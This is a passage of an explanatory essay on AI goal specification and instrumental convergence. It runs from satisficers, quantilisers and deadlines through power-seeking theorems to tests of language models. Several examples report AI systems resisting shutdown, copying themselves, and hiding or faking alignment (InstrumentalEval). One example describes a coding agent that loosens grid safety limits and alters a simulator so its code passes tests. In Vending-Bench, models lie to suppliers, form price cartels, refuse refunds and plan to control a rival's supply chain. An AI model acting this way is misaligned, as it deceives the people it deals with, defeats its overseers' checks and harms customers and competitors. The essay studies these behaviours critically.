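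Years earlier, a commenter on the *Superintelligence* reading group made a similar proposal, to tell the machine to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The commenter argued that a machine unable to understand the second part of the instruction couldn't be trusted to understand "ten paperclips" either. Language models strengthen this argument because they can interpret both parts. "Without disturbing the world" is still vague, because even making toast disturbs the world slightly by using up someone's bread.

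### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon used the idea to describe how people make decisions, since most of us stop looking once we find something good enough.

With a threshold of 0.95, a satisficer accepts plain toasting, which scores 0.98. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that gets one point per paperclip and has a target of nine points. The agent is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten paperclips, so it doesn't need to keep recounting them.

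All four toast plans pass the threshold of 0.95, so the rule lets the robot pick any of them, including the one that keeps the family away from the plug. A robot that considered simple plans first and took the first acceptable one would probably be safe, but its safety would come from the order of its search rather than from the threshold.

Building a maximiser is also an acceptable plan for a satisficer. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, observes that maximising can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. A maximiser would deliver the toast with probability 0.9995, so a satisficer could meet its goal by handing the job to one. The claim that satisficers "want" to do this goes further than the definition, which only makes the plan acceptable.

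Setting the threshold too high causes a worse problem. If the owner demands a 99.92 per cent chance of toast, the only plan in the table that passes is the one that stops anyone from unplugging the toaster. So a designer must know roughly what ordinary methods can achieve before choosing the threshold.

### Choosing from ordinary plans

A satisficer has no preference for ordinary plans. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser in 2015 to address this. Designers start with a collection of plans weighted by how often people would normally choose them. The machine ranks these plans by expected score and picks one at random from the best portion, such as the top tenth.

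In a hypothetical million ordinary mornings, people simply toast the bread on 900,000, also get out a spare toaster on 99,000, and add backup power on 999. On the remaining morning, somebody does all of this and stops everyone else from touching the plug. The best tenth is the 100,000 mornings on which people do more than toast the bread. A machine choosing from those at random will add only the spare toaster 99 per cent of the time, and will keep people away from the plug once in 100,000. Its chance of making the toast is just over 0.995, nearly as good as the maximiser's.

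If *q* is the portion that the machine chooses from, the general rule is:

chance of picking a plan ≤ the plan's ordinary probability ÷ *q*

If *q* is one tenth, the machine is at most ten times as likely as a person to choose any given plan. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that the machine's expected harm is also at most ten times that of choosing plans as people do. If *q* is one hundredth, the limit is a hundred times.

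This protects against plans that are rare among people, even if nobody has identified them as harmful. It also makes the machine unlikely to hand its job to a maximiser, as long as people rarely do so. That may not hold for software engineers, who often write optimising programs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to use the same method in any new agents it builds.

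The limit of one in 100,000 protects less when a machine makes many choices. A company with 100,000 toast robots would expect about one each morning to keep a family away from the plug. If a harmful plan takes six steps and the machine applies the top-tenth rule to each one separately, the limit can rise tenfold at each step, or a millionfold in total. It then offers no protection against a plan with an original probability of one in a million. Taylor likewise found that ordinary quantilisers behave badly in repeated games.

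*Embedded Agency* also warns that owners will be tempted to make *q* smaller, because performance seems to improve until the system suddenly fails. In the toast example, a system choosing from the best thousandth would keep people away from the plug one time in 1,000, while one choosing from the best millionth would do it every time.

The method's safety also depends on the original collection of plans. *When to use quantilization* argues that the actions people demonstrate can have complicated effects far into the future, so even the ordinary plans might not be low-risk. If the harm from those plans is unknown, a limit of ten times that harm is unknown too. The method is better suited to jobs with limited consequences where doing slightly better than a person is enough, such as making toast.

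### How much optimisation is too much

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider scores that depend only on outcomes and only approximately match what the designer wants. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained robot that moves at random will probably just fall over. But a sufficiently capable system that maximises the score will cause a catastrophe unless designers put an impractically large amount of information about their preferences into it.

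In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. This creates a risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could close this loophole once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible loopholes to close them all in advance.

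Their proof assumes that knowing what a designer thinks of one outcome gives no information about what they think of any other. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but knowing the designer's view of one group still gives no information about the others. Human preferences are more regular. For example, someone who objects to a robot controlling access to the kitchen will probably object to it controlling access to the bathroom. The amount of information needed in practice could therefore be much smaller than the theorem suggests.

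Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their limited agent chooses a mix of plans, *P*, that makes the following as large as possible:

λ × expected score − distance between *P* and P₀

P₀ is a safe starting mix, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. Here λ sets the pressure to optimise, so a higher value makes the agent less cautious, whereas in the side-effect penalty it makes the agent more cautious. If the million ordinary mornings are the starting mix, the chance that the agent keeps people away from the plug is about five in a million when λ is 100 and about 96 per cent when λ is 20,000.

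By the theorem, under mild conditions, some flawed score and some level of pressure will produce better results than the starting mix, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and therefore calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

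### Setting a deadline

The toast robot's goal already has a time limit, which can be written as:

score = 1 if toast is on the plate at time T, and 0 otherwise

Nothing the robot does after eight can change its score, so it has no reason to keep checking the plate, guard its plug or gather supplies. A similar deadline would help with Bostrom's machine. If only paperclips finished by Friday count, discovering a mistake on Saturday is useless. *Superintelligence 12* suggests short time horizons for another reason: they make long investments in infrastructure or greater intelligence less worthwhile than doing the task right away.

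Telling the robot to have the toast ready "as soon as possible" discourages delay but sets no time to stop, so the robot might go on checking whether it had succeeded. "By eight o'clock" ends the checking at eight but allows extra measures before then. A deadline rules out plans that take too long, so it restricts a faster machine less.

A robot whose goal covers only what happens by eight has no reason to avoid a plan that makes toast on time but starts a kitchen fire just after eight. The deadline therefore works best alongside a penalty for side effects, including those that occur after eight.

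Owners will also want toast again tomorrow. If they ask for a slice every morning, long-term preparation becomes somewhat useful again, because backup power installed today will help for years. But the robot also has a reason not to antagonise the family, who might get rid of it and so stop it from making toast in the future. If people can easily overpower the robot, avoiding removal should usually matter more to its plans than preparing for the long term.

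### Whether anyone would build the maximiser

LeCun mainly objected that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be stupid enough to give it an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared doing so to building a car without brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi similarly asked why anyone would build a coffee-fetching robot without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a human life.

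Russell replied that people give powerful systems the wrong objectives all the time, and gave Facebook, LeCun's employer, as an example. LeCun had said that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that capable engineers had chosen the wrong objective for a system used by billions of people. But it also supports LeCun, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective. That would work with a more capable system only if people noticed the problem in time and could still change the objective.

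Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether useful machines need to be maximisers. Perfect maximising would take more computation than any physical system could perform, so every real system falls short of it, many by a long way. Grace imagines a robot that tidies the house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would do this reliably without looking for strange new methods or trying to improve itself.

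Grace also challenges Omohundro's view that systems will become more consistent by correcting their own contradictions. Fixing one contradiction at a time need not turn a system into a maximiser. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, yet values bananas, oranges and pears equally.

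Customers want machines that can work out how to achieve a goal without step-by-step instructions, which creates an economic incentive to build systems more like maximisers. But if such systems tend to cause damage, customers will avoid them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Grace expects the market to settle somewhere in between, though probably closer to maximising than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the customer.

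Owners of toast robots would notice the two mornings in a hundred when there is no toast, so manufacturers could compete to raise the chance of toast to 0.995 and then 0.999. They wouldn't let their robots keep owners out of the kitchen, because owners would return the robots. They would have less reason to stop a robot from buying the bakery's last loaves every evening as a precaution, since the neighbours who went without bread wouldn't be their customers.

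Language models give sceptics further support. AI Frontiers argues that these models became good at reasoning mostly by imitating people, without becoming maximisers, and says it is hard to imagine one obsessively recounting paperclips. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) argues that such stories reveal less about AI than about our intuitions and fears. But AI Frontiers also warns that a second stage of training rewards newer models for correct answers that a computer can check. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that people sometimes couldn't understand, and it could make models less human-like again.

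The LessWrong essay on the flaw in the paperclip story argues that training could produce a maximiser by accident, with a goal that nobody chose. *Take Goodhart Seriously* suggests how this might happen. Training a system to perform better and act more independently favours any behaviour that gives it more ways to score well, including staying switched on and gaining new abilities. Human controls close off some of those ways, so training could also favour resisting those controls.

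In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) think superintelligent AI will very likely show goal-oriented behaviour. Even if they are right, a system can work reliably towards a goal without taking every step that would make success slightly more likely. Grace accepts that there may be pressures towards maximising, but argues that nobody has shown how quickly these pressures would change a given system, or how close to a maximiser it would have to be before it caused a disaster.

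## Mathematical results on which goals favour gaining power

The toast robot kept the family away from its plug because of its particular score and the odds of each plan. Omohundro and Bostrom argue more generally that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, a claim known as instrumental convergence. If they are right, a trivial goal offers little reassurance, because a machine that makes toast and one that researches cancer would both have uses for money, electricity and freedom from interruption. Mathematicians and computer scientists have turned parts of this claim into theorems, but philosophers dispute what the theorems imply about real machines.

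### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make success more likely for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

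In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates Bostrom's premise from his inference, and adds a stronger claim that warnings of catastrophe depend on:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

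Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want money too, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Similarly, a toast-making robot might have a use for the neighbour's savings and still leave them alone because it has other concerns. A robot that cared only about toast would lack that restraint, so the inference that a machine will pursue whatever is useful to it is easiest to defend for the single-minded machines of the old stories.

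### Why most goals favour open options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known result. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, such as "in the kitchen" or "off". A reward function sets the reward the agent collects in each state, and an optimal agent follows the route that collects the most reward.

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors. The left door switches it off for good. The right door leads to a hall, from which it can settle permanently in either the kitchen or the garden. Give each of these three final outcomes a random value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties practically never happen. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies behind the right door two times in three. If the hall leads to *k* final outcomes instead of two, the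 rule is:

chance that the right door is better = k ÷ (k + 1)

With ten outcomes the chance is 91 per cent, and with a thousand it is 99.9 per cent. Being off is usually not the best outcome for the robot because it is only one of many, so this result doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

The calculation assumes the robot cares about the long run. If it cared only about the next moment, it would compare being off with being in the hall, and each would be better half the time.

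Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* as follows:

power(s) = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't change it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The fraction at the front converts a total over time into an average per step, and the formula averages the result over many possible reward functions.

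If each reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of the single random reward available to the robot. The hall has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. Power in this sense need not be power over people. For example, Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would leave them with fewer options.

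"Most reward functions" also has a precise meaning, which doesn't depend on picking rewards at random. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1, for example, can be assigned to the kitchen, the garden and being off in six ways. Four of these arrangements put the highest reward behind the right door, and two put it on being off. Turner and colleagues compare counting the arrangements to a vote. Most reward functions favour the right door if, for any set of rewards, at least as many arrangements strictly favour it as strictly favour the left.

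The theorem applies only when relabelling the states can turn the smaller set of options into part of the larger one. Real environments rarely have such neat symmetry, but Turner and colleagues also prove a version with looser conditions for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. They illustrate this version with a position in the video game Pac-Man where moving left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

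Gaining power isn't always the best move. In another of their examples, one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to one with a power of 2/3, but the move to the less powerful position is best for two-thirds of random reward functions. Similarly, a robot on its way to the toaster would have more options at a hardware shop, but it has no reason to go there first.

These proofs concern perfectly optimal agents, so they are open to Grace's objection that no physical system can maximise perfectly. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the result to a wide range of imperfect decision procedures, provided that changing their settings could redirect them to other goals. He also proves that as the power at stake grows, a larger share of those settings leads to power-seeking.

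### Applying the theorem to toast

The theorem treats each outcome as having its own value, but a toast goal gives the same value to every outcome in which the toast arrives. Suppose the bread is already in the toaster, which will pop it up by eight without any help. The robot could switch itself off, wait in the kitchen or go out to the garden, and each choice would score 1. Rearranging these identical scores changes nothing, so no arrangement favours staying on. Even a tiny penalty for using electricity would make switching off the best choice.

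While the bread is still in the bag, the robot scores 0 if it is switched off and can score 1 if it stays on. It therefore has a reason to stay on until it has done its part. This follows directly from the toast goal, without a theorem about most goals.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) generalises the point to any goal that requires a machine to keep running for some time. Shutting the machine down before then makes success less likely, however it came to have the goal. Clark limits the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction. A robot unsure whether the family still wanted toast would have a reason to let them switch it off.

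Such a robot has an incentive to resist shutdown only if it has some worthwhile way to prevent it. Without one, being shut down would still be a worse outcome by the robot's goal, but Clark calls this a regret rather than an incentive. Even a robot that could prevent a shutdown might not attack people. It might comply, or make itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off.

The wider worry would return if the machine's goal were open-ended. A robot that wants as much toast as possible never reaches a point where being off is just as good, unless something else will keep making toast equally well. The worry would also return if training often gave machines goals that nobody chose and that resembled a random draw. Krakovna and Kramar explored a version of this second assumption in 2023. According to Clark, they argue formally that an agent which learns some goal compatible with its training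 is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that training produces such a goal and don't measure how often it does.

That frequency matters far more than the number of outcomes. Suppose training gives 99 out of 100 robots the intended goal, which makes them indifferent to shutdown once the bread is in the toaster, and gives the remaining robot a random goal. If a running robot could reach ten outcomes, about 0.9 per cent of all robots would prefer to stay on. If it could reach a million, 1 per cent would.

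Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In his thesis, Turner goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world. This is his unproven judgement about how the mathematics extends to reality.

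### How much the goal still matters

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney asks what we can say about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. His agents face a finite series of choices and chance events, and maximise the expected score of the final outcome. He draws their scores at random, assuming only that the draw favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of scores, and almost never makes an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

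Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to. Which of these holds depends on what "more powerful" means. In the table, an option is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes that the agent can bring about.

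| What makes one position more powerful | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers all the options of the other position, and more | Strict |
| It extends those options in every direction, as extra money or energy might | Absolute |
| It offers all those options and more, but only after someone relabels the outcomes | Weak |
| It extends them in every direction, but only after someone relabels the outcomes | Strict |

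A choice between two toasters shows why relabelling can weaken the result. The first toaster produces white toast with probability 1/2, brown with probability 1/3 and burnt with probability 1/6. The second has two settings. One produces white toast with probability 1/3 and brown with probability 1/2, and the other produces white with probability 1/6 and brown with probability 2/3. Both settings burn the toast with probability 1/6. If you swap the labels "white" and "brown", the second toaster offers everything the first does and more. But a robot will choose the second toaster only if it prefers brown toast to white, and a robot with random preferences is equally likely to prefer either.

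Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One machine lets a robot rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. Which machine gives the robot more useful power depends on what it wants. A robot that is happy with anything except burnt toast is certain to be happy if it uses the first machine, but has a 5/6 chance with the second. A robot that is happy only with a perfect slice has a 1/3 chance with the first and a 1/2 chance with the second.

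This limit matters less for an agent that could gain nearly complete control, because control over everything includes whatever kind of power it needs for its goal. Tarsney expects such control to tempt most agents, unless seeking it would have major downsides or their prospects without it are already good. If future AI systems live among many rivals and none has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, he thinks convergence may be of little use in predicting their behaviour.

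An open-ended goal can justify a much riskier attempt to seize control than a bounded one, even if both are equally trivial. Suppose a robot has a 98 per cent chance of delivering its one slice of toast by ordinary means, and a failed attempt to seize control would prevent the delivery. It should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 98 per cent. Now suppose that its score is proportional to the number of slices it ever makes, and that controlling the planet would yield a million times as many as staying in the kitchen. Any chance of success better than one in a million then makes the attempt worthwhile, even if failure would leave it with no toast at all.

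An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want incompatible things and won't give way, as when a robot and a family both want the last slice of bread.

### Survival and keeping the same goal

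Random goals may not favour survival as strongly as Turner and colleagues' model suggests. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires, and found only biases towards certain choices. Clark reports that these include biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more options for later. But Gallow found no bias towards survival, and concluded that we shouldn't give better than even odds that an agent will choose to promote its own survival.

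His finding is consistent with the theorem because the two models represent shutdown differently. When shutdown is a single state that nothing follows, surviving and keeping options open are the same thing. In reality, the world carries on after a machine stops, and the machine's goal may be about what happens then. A robot could even favour being off if its replacement would make more toast. Gallow's objection is therefore about whether the mathematics of shutdown applies in other settings. Clark replies that a machine has a reason to survive if its goal requires it to keep running, but concedes that showing the direction of an incentive without its size doesn't predict behaviour.

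Another dispute is whether a rational agent would protect its goal from change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. On its account, an agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. Suppose a robot is trying to get toast at seven o'clock but no longer wants it at half past. By then it has no toast goal to neglect, so at no time has it failed to take the means to a goal it had.

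The timing objection is convincing if the goal fades by itself. It is less convincing if the robot has to do something to lose the goal, such as install an update. At seven, when it still wants toast, it has the same reason to refuse the update as Gandhi has to refuse the pill. Bostrom's argument for goal preservation relies on cases like this. The objection doesn't affect the theorems, because they take the agent's goal as fixed. It also doesn't affect the arguments about resources and staying switched on, since it challenges only the goal preservation item on Bostrom's list.

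### The gap between avoiding shutdown and taking over

Thorstad accepts Turner and colleagues' proofs but argues that they don't establish the catastrophic claim. His simplest objection is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that value the future highly will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which could include helping people, saving whales or drinking green tea.

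Thorstad also questions what it means to count outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has a thousand states and the robot's only alternatives are the kitchen and the garden, a random goal will favour Dreamland 1,000 times in 1,002, or 99.8 per cent of the time. If the argument that most agents would resist shutdown is sound, most agents would also enter Dreamland willingly, and designers would have an easy way to make them safe.

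A defender might answer that a sensible agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, so the thousand states shouldn't count separately. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but points out that it abandons the original argument. If we need to know which differences an agent cares about before we can count its options, we can't predict its behaviour from that count without information about its goals. The example is an objection to how people apply the theorem, which holds with or without Dreamland.

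Thorstad also objects that some possible goals are easier to acquire than others. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would give the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more arrangements of the values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by noting that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

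The objection is strong against treating the share of possible goals as a probability. Thorstad is less convincing when he expects a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning to conclude reliably that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. It might well reach that conclusion and not act on it, since knowing what is right doesn't guarantee the motivation to do it. He shows that the theorems leave out how agents acquire their goals, but not that training will produce safe goals.

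### Whether the concept is coherent

Arepo (2026) criticises the concept more broadly in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction about the real world. Arepo suspects that no definition can fix this, and thinks that even on the most charitable reading the concept is a poor guide to how AI behaves. Arepo also warns that relying on it may distort priorities in AI safety and even encourage warlike and nationalistic attitudes. Arepo describes the essay as a work in progress by a non-expert.

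"Incoherent" is too strong, because Tarsney's definitions are precise enough to prove theorems about. But his results support part of Arepo's complaint. The only result in which an agent is practically certain to choose power requires one position to improve on another in every direction, and Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely if ever meet that condition. Arepo's objection doesn't invalidate the proofs and mainly concerns what people infer from them.

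The loose version can still be useful. An online encyclopedia entry, *instrumental convergence*, describes a scenario in which we find a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could infer that technologically advanced aliens had built it for some purpose without knowing which one, because many different goals would lead to building something like it. This inference about useful means is reasonable, but we couldn't tell from it how far the aliens would go to obtain them.

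Arepo also criticises how people have applied the concept to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That incident is poor evidence for convergence in any case, because the model's behaviour might have come from its hacking task rather than from anything most goals share. A better test would give the same system many unrelated goals, including trivial ones, and offer it the same opportunity to gain power each time.

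## Tests of language models given ordinary goals

InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios, comes close to such a test. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to check whether language models with ordinary assignments would turn to means such as copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. The researchers reported cases in which a model assigned only to make money started trying to replicate itself.

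Many of the assignments are mundane or worthy. In one, the model helps to organise a climate conference and notices that some influential sceptics plan to attend. In another, it manages three people on a five-day project. One of them falls ill, and the model must report to a boss who may replace it. The scenarios fall into six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, running extra copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception.

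The model under test writes one answer to each scenario. A second language model marks the answer as positive if it finds the behaviour in question. The tested model only describes what it would do, so it doesn't hack or copy anything.

*InstrumentalEval*, a re-implementation in a public library of AI tests, gives a rate of 53.9 per cent for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that also judged its own answers. The results varied widely by topic, with positive answers to 19 of the 20 shutdown scenarios and to none of the 11 on deception.

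He and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more likely, and the models they tested that relied on it most did show the behaviour more often. A reading group objected in its notes on the paper that most of these models also differed in other ways. The only clean comparison was between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. The group also thought the scenarios encouraged the behaviour. The climate scenario, for example, includes a request for any steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that proposes a covert step may just be following instructions.

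A positive answer therefore doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own, because it might be following a hint or continuing the kind of story in which AIs behave this way. Even in the plainer sense of "goal", one written answer is weak evidence. The evidence would be better if the model kept finding ways to stay switched on across different situations, including ones that didn't suggest the idea.

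### One added instruction

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran the same scenarios on Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models, with a short instruction added to the end of each. One instruction was to prioritise completing the objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources needed for it. The other forbade deception, resisting shutdown, self-copying and similar behaviour. For one of the larger models, 81.69 per cent of answers were positive with the first instruction and 2.82 per cent with the second. Those percentages correspond to 58 and 2 answers out of 71, although the benchmark has 76 scenarios.

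The gap is too large to be chance, but it is between results from two opposite instructions. Hoscilowicz did not report results without either instruction, so we can't tell how much each one changed the model's usual behaviour. The second instruction also lists much of what the judge was looking for, so the low rate mainly measures obedience. Obedience is still useful, because the owner of a toast-making robot could tell it not to resist being switched off, and a model like this one would probably write a plan that complied, though a malicious owner could just as easily tell it to resist.

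Models trained only to predict text were less responsive, and still gave positive answers about a quarter of the time when the instruction forbade the behaviour. Among the models with further training, the larger ones had slightly lower rates under that instruction. But the difference was only one answer in one pair of models and four in the other, which is very weak evidence about whether capability makes this behaviour more or less common.

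### One model at sixteen stages of training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided the problem of mismatched models by following a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers had released saved copies from many stages, and the researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 scenarios. The table shows five of the copies.

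| Stage of training | Positive answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems. AI Frontiers had warned that this kind of training might make models less human-like. In this test, the model gave fewer positive answers at the end of reinforcement learning than at the start, and more than half of the earlier rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly noise, since the rate was 34.2 per cent at step 175 and 38.2 per cent at step 275. Positive answers also fell in a larger model from the same family,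 from 27 to 17, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last stages.

They suggest that training on maths problems offers little reward for gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, so it may narrow a model's behaviour rather than lead it to pursue wider goals. They also point out that the model may still be able to reason about such strategies and may only have become less likely to express that reasoning.

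Disagreement between the two judges is a bigger difficulty. GPT-4o was the main judge, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the same answers as a check. On average they agreed on 68.75 per cent of answers. Agreement was lowest at the peak (55 per cent) and highest at the end (88 per cent).

Even these figures overstate how reliable the judging was. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 9 of the 76 answers as positive. A second judge that marked every answer negative would have agreed with it on the other 67 (88 per cent). The same calculation gives 75 per cent for the first stage and 54 per cent for the peak, close to the reported 75 and 55. Gemini therefore probably marked hardly any answers as positive at any stage, in which case the rise and fall exist only in GPT-4o's judgements. To settle this, people would need to read a sample of the answers, as Alparslan and colleagues recommend.

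### Shortcuts that agents actually take

Wiedermann-Möller and Dung (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested agents' actions instead of their written plans. The agents carried out seven tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. Eight versions of the set-up varied conditions such as whether anyone was monitoring the agent, how clear the instructions were and whether the official procedure could succeed.

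Making the shortcut the only way to complete the task had the largest effect, raising the adjusted rate of such behaviour by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the calculation for the toast robot. On this evidence, an owner takes a greater risk by forbidding the only way of making toast than by stressing how badly they want it.

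The behaviour was also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9 per cent. Capable agents do not all show it to the same degree, so the usefulness of a shortcut is a poor guide to whether a particular model will take it.

### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, gives models a longer and more ordinary job in *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, haggles with them by email, sets prices, and handles complaints and refund requests. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it. The instructions tell the model to maximise its profits and state that only its bank balance at the end of the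 year will count. The goal is trivial, and although it has a deadline, it has no upper limit on profit.

Early models were mostly a danger to the business they were running. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model failed in some runs because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The politics students expected this kind of failure from AI. Newer models run the business competently, but most of them also cheat.

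The balances in the table are averages from the solo version of the test. Andon Labs observed the conduct in either the solo version or the arena, where rival models run machines at the same location. Most of the table comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
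| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never joined a cartel |

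Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one clear case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly the reduced amounts. In another, from a different run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received. The rival matched the false price.

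Customers also did badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. The model at one point wrote that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals.

The clearest example of a model seeking power for a trivial end comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. To sell more snacks, Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

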